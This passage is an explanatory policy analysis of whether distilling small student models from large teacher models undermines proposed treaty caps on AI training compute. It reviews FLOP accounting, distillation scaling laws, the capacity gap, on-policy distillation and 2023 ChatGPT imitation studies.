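# Distillation from large teacher models as a way around training-compute limits

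## What distillation is and why a compute cap may miss it

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. The teacher is usually larger and took far more computation to train. Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own expensive models, and some have been accused of using it on a competitor's. Several draft treaties would set a *compute cap*, a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model. A student can stay far below such a cap and still get much of its ability from a teacher that took hundreds of times more computation to train. How much this weakens a cap depends on how much ability the student actually gains, what distillation costs, and exactly what computation the drafts count.

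### What it costs to train and to run a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called *parameters*, used in a fixed pattern of calculations. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that came next in an existing text, then adjusts every parameter slightly so that this token would have scored higher. The first large run of this kind, usually over trillions of tokens, is *pre-training*. Any later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, is *post-training*.

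The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb for counting them. To run a model on one token, the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOP per token. Training needs that forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how the error depends on each parameter and costs about twice as much again. That makes $6N$ per token, and for a training text of $D$ tokens

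$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND.$$

A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is roughly what 300 NVIDIA A100 chips could do in a week at their full rated speed, which real runs don't reach. The rule leaves out the cost of attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, puts that cost at typically under 10% of the total. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ counts only those parameters.

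### Probabilities and written text

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), but the idea is older. In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and colleagues compressed a large group of models into a single small one. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a 2015 thesis, describes Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's method as similar in principle.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean started from the observation that a trained model's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. A label that just reads "BMW" contains none of this. They therefore trained the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities, after softening them with a "temperature" $T$:

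$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for option $i$. A higher $T$ evens out the probabilities, so the small ones count for more in training.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested a large network, the teacher, and a smaller one, the student, on a standard set of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors, and the student made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities, it made 74. In a further experiment, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. After a single setting was corrected, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits contained enough information about what a 3 looks like.

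Ordinary training teaches a student language model to predict the one token that came next in the text. Distillation from probabilities instead trains it to match the teacher's full distribution over the vocabulary at every token.

The cruder method is to train the student on text the teacher has written, such as answers, worked solutions or computer code. The student then gets only the chosen token at each step, not the teacher's probability distribution over possible tokens. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI calls the word "distillation" inaccurate for this method, but common usage covers both methods. For example, *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, defines distillation as training one model on the outputs of another.

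For a treaty, the practical difference is who can get each kind of data. Any customer of a commercial model can collect its text, but normally only the model's owner can get the complete logits. With an *open-weight model* (one whose parameters anyone can download), anyone who runs a copy can get them too. Once someone has downloaded the model, the company can't cut off their access the way it can close a customer's account.

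### Why the drafts cap training

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* for regulating models by training FLOP, which roughly tracks their abilities. A developer can calculate the figure before training from the planned model size and amount of data, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure from chip use without seeing the data or code.

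Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is difficult to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. But they make this argument "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and distillation changes the algorithm. They accept that algorithms improve, and regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion. Distillation fits that description badly, because it reduces the developer's training compute by using computation someone else has already done, and this reduction is available as soon as the developer has access to the teacher.

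Another reason treaty drafters prefer to limit training is that frontier runs take thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can hope to find. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few once trained. A state also cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy of a model, since the parameters of the top open models fit into about a terabyte. The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), rests on a similar limit.

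The MIRI draft controls training but lets people keep running existing models, on the view that these are not catastrophically dangerous. Barnett says this works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and models under the threshold stay harmless. Barnett lists threats to these conditions that include training spread over many small clusters and steady improvement in algorithms, and distillation is another such threat.

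### Three amounts of computation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the full cost of a distillation as a sum. With the rule of thumb put in, it reads

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,$$

where $S$ stands for the student and $T$ for the teacher, $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on, and $D_T$ the number the teacher was trained on. The terms are, in order, *student training compute*, *teacher inference compute* (the cost of running the teacher to produce text or probabilities) and *teacher training compute*.

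In the original equation, each of the two teacher terms is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much of that term counts. Someone who already has a teacher need not count its training again, and someone who stores the teacher's probabilities can reuse them for many students. Busbridge and colleagues set these factors to find out when distillation is worthwhile. A treaty drafter has to specify in law how much of each term counts toward the compute cap.

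The table shows the calculation for two cases. The first uses Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose written outputs were used to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the second, which is hypothetical, a 400-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens supplies probabilities for one trillion tokens to an 8-billion-parameter student.

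| | Written text: DeepSeek-R1 to a 32-billion student, 4 billion tokens | Probabilities: invented 400-billion teacher, 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher training compute | about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Teacher inference compute | about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
| Student training compute | about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |

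Training the teacher took about 5,000 times as much compute as training the student in the DeepSeek case, and 750 times as much in the invented one. The DeepSeek ratio overstates the savings from distillation, because the table leaves out the compute already used to pre-train the Qwen model. The ratio of teacher inference compute to student training compute is $N_T/3N_S$, so running the teacher takes more compute than training the student when the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. In the invented case, it takes about 17 times as much.

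Inspectors who apply a cap to single training runs would count only the bottom row. The teacher was trained in a separate run, perhaps by another company years earlier, and running the teacher is not training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that existing thresholds likewise apply to training but not to running models.

That depends on the wording of the law, though, and legislators have sometimes chosen different wording. Ansari lists the EU's AI Act as not addressing inference, but Recital 111, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes "synthetic data generation" in the cumulative compute total, and a teacher model that writes training text is generating synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act explicitly names distillation, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note.

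Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer might exploit the gap by training a large teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a student that falls below. They propose either regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lowering the threshold for students by the amount of computation saved, which they estimate at up to about tenfold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify a treaty, repeats the warning, citing them.

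The tenfold figure is uncertain because Pistillo and Villalobos base it largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers, not on how much computation a developer saves at equal ability. One set of experiments they plot shows a 60% saving, or a 2.5-fold reduction, while another example they cite used 50 times less computation than its teacher. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure savings. Looking at later models, Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across broad abilities. It doubts that this saving reaches tenfold, but thinks much larger gains are possible on narrow tasks.

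### Where the teacher comes from

A treaty's options for dealing with a student model depend on the legal status of its teacher. A developer may have trained the teacher before the treaty, lawfully afterwards (in a project exempt from the cap or in a state that never joined), or in violation of the cap.

The legal problem is simplest when the teacher was trained in breach of the cap, because the large training run was itself the violation. Finding that run is a job for chip tracking and inspection, whatever the treaty says about distillation. Distillation does make the violation easier to hide, since a small student can pass for a lawful model while the teacher is kept out of sight.

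A developer who distills from a teacher trained before the treaty breaks no rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and that training gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Both estimates are above the cap in their draft treaty, and copies of the two models are stored on an unknown number of hard drives. Owners of closed models would keep theirs too. A ban on new large training runs would leave all of these models available as teachers for as long as people are allowed to run them.

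Teacher models trained lawfully after the treaty takes effect could be a bigger problem than earlier ones, because they could keep improving while everyone else's models did not. Scher and colleagues list countries outside the agreement as one way it might fail, and they propose mainly export controls on chips and pressure on those countries in response. If such a country still trained a stronger model and published its parameters, developers inside the treaty would have a teacher that none of them could lawfully have built. An exempt project raises a milder version of the same problem, since somebody must decide who may query its model and how they may use the outputs.

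These lawful teachers matter most for how a treaty is worded. Unless a clause counts the teacher's computation or restricts the use of its outputs, an inspector who found such a student would have no grounds to object.

### Spreading ability and extending it

One concern about student models is that they bring existing abilities to small hardware. The MIRI draft would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Distillation adds less to this concern when the teacher's weights are open, because a few chips can often run the teacher itself. It adds more when the student is meant to run on a laptop, or when the teacher is closed, because the copier gets a model that no company can switch off.

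How dangerous this spread is depends on the teacher. If today's models are safe enough to leave running, as Scher and colleagues assume, weaker copies of them should be too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an international scheme need only govern the frontier as it advances, because those with the most compute can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. This argument is less reassuring under a treaty that halts the frontier, because the defenders' lead would stop growing.

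The other fear is that student models will become more capable than any existing model. Simple copying seems a poor way to achieve this, as Epoch AI argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up and that overtaking takes new ideas. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines another route, which the philosopher Toby Ord had described earlier. A model that spends longer on a problem often finds a better answer. Developers collect these better answers and train a new model of similar size to produce answers of that quality quickly. They then give the new model extra time on problems and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved by a similar mechanism. Most of the extra computation could go into running models rather than training them, so each training run might stay under the cap.

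Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for this is circumstantial. The cost of running one broad set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, and developers increasingly build small models that are cheap to run. Both trends make good training text cheaper to produce, but neither shows that anyone has achieved a cycle in which each model produces training text for the next.

Reusing old models matters more under a compute cap than when training compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models*, from 2023, estimated that reuse could replace very little new computation. It would multiply effective compute by at most 1.1 if effective budgets grew 10.5-fold a year, and by at most 1.4 if they grew 3.3-fold. The benefit is small because, with growth like that, last year's computation is always small compared with this year's. A compute cap is meant to stop that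 growth. Under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, a teacher trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP before the treaty embodies ten times as much computation as any new run could lawfully add.

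## What students gain from a teacher's probabilities

The ratios of 5,000 and 750 to one given earlier compare training compute, not how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires. Researchers have measured this fairly carefully for students that learn from a teacher's probabilities, and the gains are far smaller than the ratios might suggest. In pre-training, a suitable teacher seems to save roughly a quarter to a half of the compute otherwise needed to train a model of the same size and quality. In post-training, the reported savings reach tenfold or more, but post-training a small model takes so little compute that a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would hardly restrict it.

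### A scaling law for distillation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple fitted one for distillation. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, not from the actual next token. Each student trained on a different part of the dataset from its teacher.

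They measure quality by *cross-entropy loss*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of about 2.3.

For ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues use a law of a well-known form:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

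$E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ or the number of training tokens $D$ grows. For distillation they fitted

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

where $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's. The first term is just the teacher's loss, because a student with unlimited size and data would end up copying the teacher exactly. The last bracket has the same form as in ordinary training, and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor in the middle represents how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher's loss falls. It depends partly on $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss that the same student would have reached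 by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and number of training tokens affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training were interchangeable if their losses matched. Their formula for the student's loss therefore uses the teacher's loss in place of its size and training tokens. It predicted the students' losses to within about 1%, including for stronger models than those used to fit it.

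Every term in the formula is positive, so it can't predict a student that is better than its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues observed such students when the teacher was smaller than the student and the student had trained on a moderate amount of data.

### The capacity gap

A better teacher lowers the first term of the formula and raises the second. The student improves until the rise outweighs the fall, after which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. This is the *capacity gap*, which researchers had often seen before without agreeing on the cause.

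Busbridge and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. In the model, teacher and student each approximate a target by adding up basic patterns. As long as the teacher uses no more patterns than the student has, each extra pattern reduces the student's error. Beyond that point, the teacher divides a fixed total weight among patterns that include some the student can't represent, which leaves less weight on those it can, and the student's error eventually starts to rise. They found the same U-shaped error curve in small neural networks, even when they kept the teacher's size fixed and only trained it for longer. The gap therefore depends on the models' general ability to learn, and size is only part of that.

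The capacity gap is a weak safeguard against distillation. It limits what a small student can gain from the very best teacher, but a developer can switch to a weaker teacher. Giving the student more parameters or more training tokens also helps, because a stronger teacher then becomes useful.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared students trained on the teacher's full probabilities with students trained only on its most likely token. The 198-million-parameter students trained on full probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that tokens to which they gave a 70% chance came next about 70% of the time. Those trained only on the most likely token were overconfident, and further training made this worse. The result doesn't carry over directly to students trained on text the teacher wrote, since developers usually sample that text at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

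### Four ways to count the cost

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training in four cases, counting the full compute for the teacher's inference only, its training only, both, or neither.

An example shows how much the cases differ. The teacher is the same invented 400-billion-parameter model as before, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter student now trains on only 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes $6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \approx 9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and running the teacher on the same tokens takes $2 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

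| What counts | When this applies | Distillation compared with ordinary training | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student training | The teacher exists and someone has stored its probabilities | Better, up to a budget that grows with student size | $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP |
| Student training and teacher inference | The teacher exists but has to process new text | Better, up to a budget that grows with student size | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP |
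| Student training and teacher training | The developer trains a teacher and stores its probabilities for reuse | Worse | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
| All three | The developer trains a teacher for a single student | Worse | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

The example shows only what distillation costs. It gives no indication of how capable the student would be.

When the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training if computation is limited. With enough computation, ordinary training catches up, though this takes longer for larger students. The limit on what a model of a given size can eventually learn depends on its parameters, not on how it was trained, so a teacher can't raise that limit but does bring the student close to it sooner.

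Distillation uses compute less efficiently than ordinary training when the total includes the teacher's training. A developer who has no teacher and wants one model of a particular size is therefore better off training it directly. This is expected, since otherwise it would take less compute to learn from the same text by training a second model first. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if the developer wants a family of students or also plans to sell access to the teacher.

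Busbridge and colleagues calculate from their formula that a 500-million-parameter student reaches a loss of 2.4 with about three quarters of the computation of ordinary training, and a 10-billion-parameter student reaches 2.2 with about half. They say these figures count all three uses of computation. That is probably a slip, because they say in the preceding paragraph that distillation always takes more computation than ordinary training when all three are counted. The figures make sense only if the teacher's training is left out.

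The first row of the table applies to developers under a cap on single training runs. If the saving is about half, a developer with a good teacher and $10^{24}$ FLOP could do as well as one with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and no teacher. That weakens the cap, but by much less than the tenfold allowance Pistillo and Villalobos suggested, and the saving is far too small to reproduce a teacher trained with $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

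The saving could be more than twofold at the cap, because savings appear to grow with the size of the student. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{24}$ FLOP is best used on a model with about 90 billion parameters, seven times the size of the largest model in the study. Nobody has published a controlled test at that scale.

Counting the teacher's inference as well as the student's training would sometimes make a large difference. With the 400-billion-parameter teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP after about 1.2 trillion tokens, instead of 21 trillion if only its own training counted. But many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the largest model in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family as having 235 billion parameters and using 22 billion for each token. Running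 that model on a token takes slightly less computation than training the 8-billion-parameter student on it, so the student could still train on about 11 trillion tokens before reaching $10^{24}$ FLOP.

If a treaty counted inference but not the teacher's training, developers could also adapt by choosing fairly small teachers trained on an enormous number of tokens. Busbridge and colleagues find that such teachers are best under that accounting because they take little compute to run.

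The experiments by Busbridge and colleagues can't settle how much reasoning ability a student gets from its teacher. They measured how well models predict web text, and the web text they used is poorly suited to teaching reasoning. Most of the models did little better than chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On easier tests, scores closely followed prediction loss.

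The conclusion that ordinary training eventually catches up may also depend on having plenty of fresh text. Beyer and colleagues found in 2022 that image classifiers benefited most from distillation when they trained on the same images many times. Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their own result. They aren't sure why, but they list the amount of repetition as one of the differences between the studies. If repetition is the cause, a developer short of data would gain more from a teacher than their formula predicts.

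### Later evidence from pre-training

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested the teacher's role more directly. They trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. Unlike the Apple team, they combined the teacher's probabilities with the real next token and searched for the best mixture for each teacher. The control was the same student trained on the same tokens without a teacher.

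Most teachers helped the student, including some that were weaker than it. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random starting point raised the student's average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.5%. The strongest teachers didn't help the most. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter one raised benchmark scores by 4.3%, the 3.8-billion-parameter one by 3.5% and the 8-billion-parameter one by 2.8%. After training on only 30 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter teacher had raised them by 4.3%.

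These relative gains are small in absolute terms. The student without a teacher averaged about 40% on the benchmarks, so a 4.3% gain is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also trained ordinary models of the same size for longer, so the gains can be expressed as savings in training data. The best distilled students, trained on 50 billion tokens, roughly matched ordinary models trained on 70 to 85 billion, depending on the measure. That is a saving of about 30% to 40%, in the same range as the Apple team's figures despite the different dataset and method.

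The two studies disagree about when a teacher's loss predicts the student's gain. Lu and Liu also found that it did for text like the training data, but not for other kinds of text or for benchmarks, where smaller teachers with long training often did better than larger ones with a lower loss. Since benchmarks are closer to what a regulator cares about, the Apple team's formula probably isn't a reliable guide to which teachers are most useful.

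The strong result for the same-sized teacher matters less for a treaty than it may seem, because anyone who had that teacher could use it instead of training a student. The teacher had trained on six times as many tokens as the student and was still the better model after distillation.

Commercial developers have also encountered the capacity gap. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes pre-training a 14-billion-parameter student with two teachers. Mistral Small 3.1 produced a better student than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, even though the comparison ignored the extra compute needed to run the larger teacher. In post-training, however, the students benefited from a more capable teacher, Mistral Medium 3.1.

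Mistral also found that a 3-billion-parameter student did better when pre-trained with a post-trained teacher than with the same teacher before post-training, especially in mathematics and code. So some of what a teacher learned in post-training can reach a student during pre-training, and a study that measures only how well the student predicts web text would largely miss this.

Other developers report good results from distillation, but usually without the comparison a treaty drafter would need. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's models as families in which distillation in pre-training gave lower loss and better benchmark results than ordinary training. They also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which distillation produced worse models than ordinary training. Minitron also uses pruning, in which NVIDIA removes parts of a large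 trained model before using distillation to repair what is left. The student therefore starts from the teacher's parameters and inherits some of the teacher's training directly, as well as through its probabilities.

The Qwen team credits distillation with "remarkably reduced costs and efforts" for its small Qwen3 models, and uses the same phrase for its image-and-text models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). In both cases, the evidence given is a table of benchmark scores against other models, which differ from Qwen's in many ways besides whether they had a teacher. An equal-compute control would train the same student without a teacher and give it the computation that the teacher had used. Developers rarely publish such a control, perhaps because they would have to pay to train a worse model.

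### On-policy distillation

So far the student has learned from the teacher's probabilities on text that already existed. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text itself and the teacher scores it. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model choosing what to do.) The method is used in post-training, where the main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards it for correct answers.

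In reinforcement learning, a student that writes a solution of several thousand tokens learns only whether the solution was right, not where any mistake occurred. A student that instead imitates the teacher's solutions gets guidance at every token, but only in situations that the teacher reaches. A weaker student soon makes an error the teacher wouldn't have made, and then has no example of how to continue.

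On-policy distillation avoids both problems. The student writes a solution $y$, the teacher reads it, and each token $y_t$ receives the score

$$r_t = \log p_T(y_t) - \log p_S(y_t)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to that token. If the student chose a token to which it had given a 50% chance and the teacher gives it only 1%, the score is about −3.9, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token in the same place again. When the two models agree, the score is zero.

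The teacher's role takes little compute because it processes the student's text in a single pass, rather than generating a solution one token at a time. It can also score a solution that the student hasn't finished.

The best-known comparison of training compute is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The Qwen team started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on text written by larger models, and compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation as ways to train it further on mathematics and code. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two annual mathematics competitions (AIME), a programming test and a set of graduate-level science questions.

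| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not given |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time. The comparison is unusually well controlled for a developer's report, because both versions started from the same model. But the 1,800 hours don't include the teacher's own training, which involved reinforcement learning. In the Apple study's terms, this is a case where the teacher already exists.

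The Qwen team also argues that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems the student could solve. As evidence, they report that the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 competition and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 one. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gain was one problem on each.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the US start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reproduced the low compute requirement and reported it in FLOP. The company first trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought its score on AIME 2024 to 60%. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70%, using $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP for the student and $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ for the teacher.

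Thinking Machines Lab puts the compute saving at 9 to 30 times, but the baseline is an estimate. The company extrapolated from the earlier training that a student learning only from written answers would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. The saving is ninefold if those answers already exist and thirtyfold if a teacher has to write them. The company didn't run reinforcement learning for this comparison. Based on the Qwen team's result, it judged that reinforcement learning would take about as much compute as training on the 2 million prompts. The tenfold saving over reinforcement learning therefore rests on a single experiment by the Qwen team.

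Reinforcement learning for small models isn't always expensive. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports post-training a model for Chinese school mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, on one eight-chip server, for a total of 13,109 GPU hours, or about $26,000. It argues that distillation has hidden costs, since on-policy distillation from DeepSeek-R1 would need at least one more such server to run the teacher.

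The Qwen3 models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, so pre-training the 8-billion-parameter one took roughly $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is above the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$. The on-policy distillation by Thinking Machines Lab took about a ten-thousandth as much, including the teacher's computation. The Qwen team's 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would come to about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP on H100 chips at their full rated speed. A developer who started from an existing open-weight model could therefore use either method many times and stay under the limit.

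A tenfold saving would matter more for abilities that take very large amounts of reinforcement learning to produce. If a company used $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP on such training, the cap would prohibit anyone from repeating it, but a student might acquire part of the ability with far less compute. The published comparisons are all at far smaller scales.

On-policy distillation requires closer access to the teacher than copying its answers does. Throughout training, the student's developer needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Thinking Machines Lab obtained these probabilities through its own online service for open-weight models. A company that offered such a service for a closed model would make the method possible there too, though companies can prevent this by hiding the probabilities from customers. *Confucius3-Math* therefore slightly overstates the restriction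 when it concludes that only someone who has the teacher's parameters can use the method.

### How much the teacher's strength matters in post-training

The Apple team's formula describes pre-training on existing text, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so it doesn't cover on-policy distillation. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest equivalent for post-training in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*. They made five teachers by training Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Then they paired every teacher with a student of every size, 25 pairs in all, and tested the students on held-out problems.

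For large students, a better teacher meant a better result. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. For the smallest student, the capacity gap appeared again: it reached 40.8% with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with the 7-billion one and 37.7% with the 14-billion one. Bao and colleagues fitted this formula to the students' peak scores:

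$$1 - G_S \approx 0.97\, N_S^{-0.30}\, N_T^{0.27}\, (1 - G_T)^{0.95}$$

$G_S$ and $G_T$ are the fractions of problems that the student and the teacher solve, and the sizes are in billions of parameters. The formula treats a teacher larger than the student as though it were the student's size. When the two sizes are equal, they nearly cancel out, and the student has about the same error rate as its teacher. Because the exponent on $N_T$ is positive, the smaller of two teachers with equal scores produces the better student.

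If this holds more widely, an enormous teacher adds little in post-training beyond what a well-trained teacher of the student's own size would. The evidence from other groups is mixed. Thinking Machines Lab says it used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one, though the company based its compute calculations on the larger model. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) reports similar gains for a 1.7-billion-parameter student whether the teacher had 4 or 14 billion parameters.

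Mistral, however, got better results from its stronger teacher in post-training, and the distillation method may partly explain why. In *SOD* (2026), a study of small models that use software tools, a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion one under standard on-policy distillation. When the researchers gave less weight to the steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the larger teacher became the better one. So the capacity gap in post-training may be partly a weakness of current methods, which developers can fix.

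Bao and colleagues' results also bear on whether distillation can produce models more capable than any that exist. In every pair where the teacher was smaller than the student, the student outperformed it. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning on a small model and transfer what it learned to a much larger one. But the larger model was no more capable than existing models. When student and teacher were the same size, the student's best score was within half a percentage point of what reinforcement learning had achieved directly.

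They also tried to build up ability in stages, with each student teaching the next larger one. In every chain, the final student scored lower than it did when taught directly by the smallest model, even though the intermediate teachers scored higher than that model. These were single runs on mathematics with one family of models. The students also got no extra thinking time between stages, which is what would produce the improvement in the cycle that Ruiloba Portilla describes. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of current practice, reports that the software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by self-distillation, with no separate teacher.

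## What students gain from a teacher's written outputs

Students can also learn from a teacher's written text alone, which takes very little computation. The two best-known students of this kind, both with 32 billion parameters, took about $5 \times 10^{18}$ and $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, a tiny fraction of a $10^{24}$ cap. However, both started from a model that Alibaba had already pre-trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP. Students trained on written reasoning have improved greatly at mathematics and programming, but there is little evidence that they gain factual knowledge.

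### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitators. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two of Meta's LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online.

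About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

Tests with known answers gave very different results. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions that can be answered using Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training text from ChatGPT | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
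|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 factual questions with answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both models worse at these questions. It also did not improve results on tests of programming or general knowledge, however much text the students trained on, whereas starting from a larger model did. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also gave a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Crowd workers often missed the errors in the students' confident, tidy answers.

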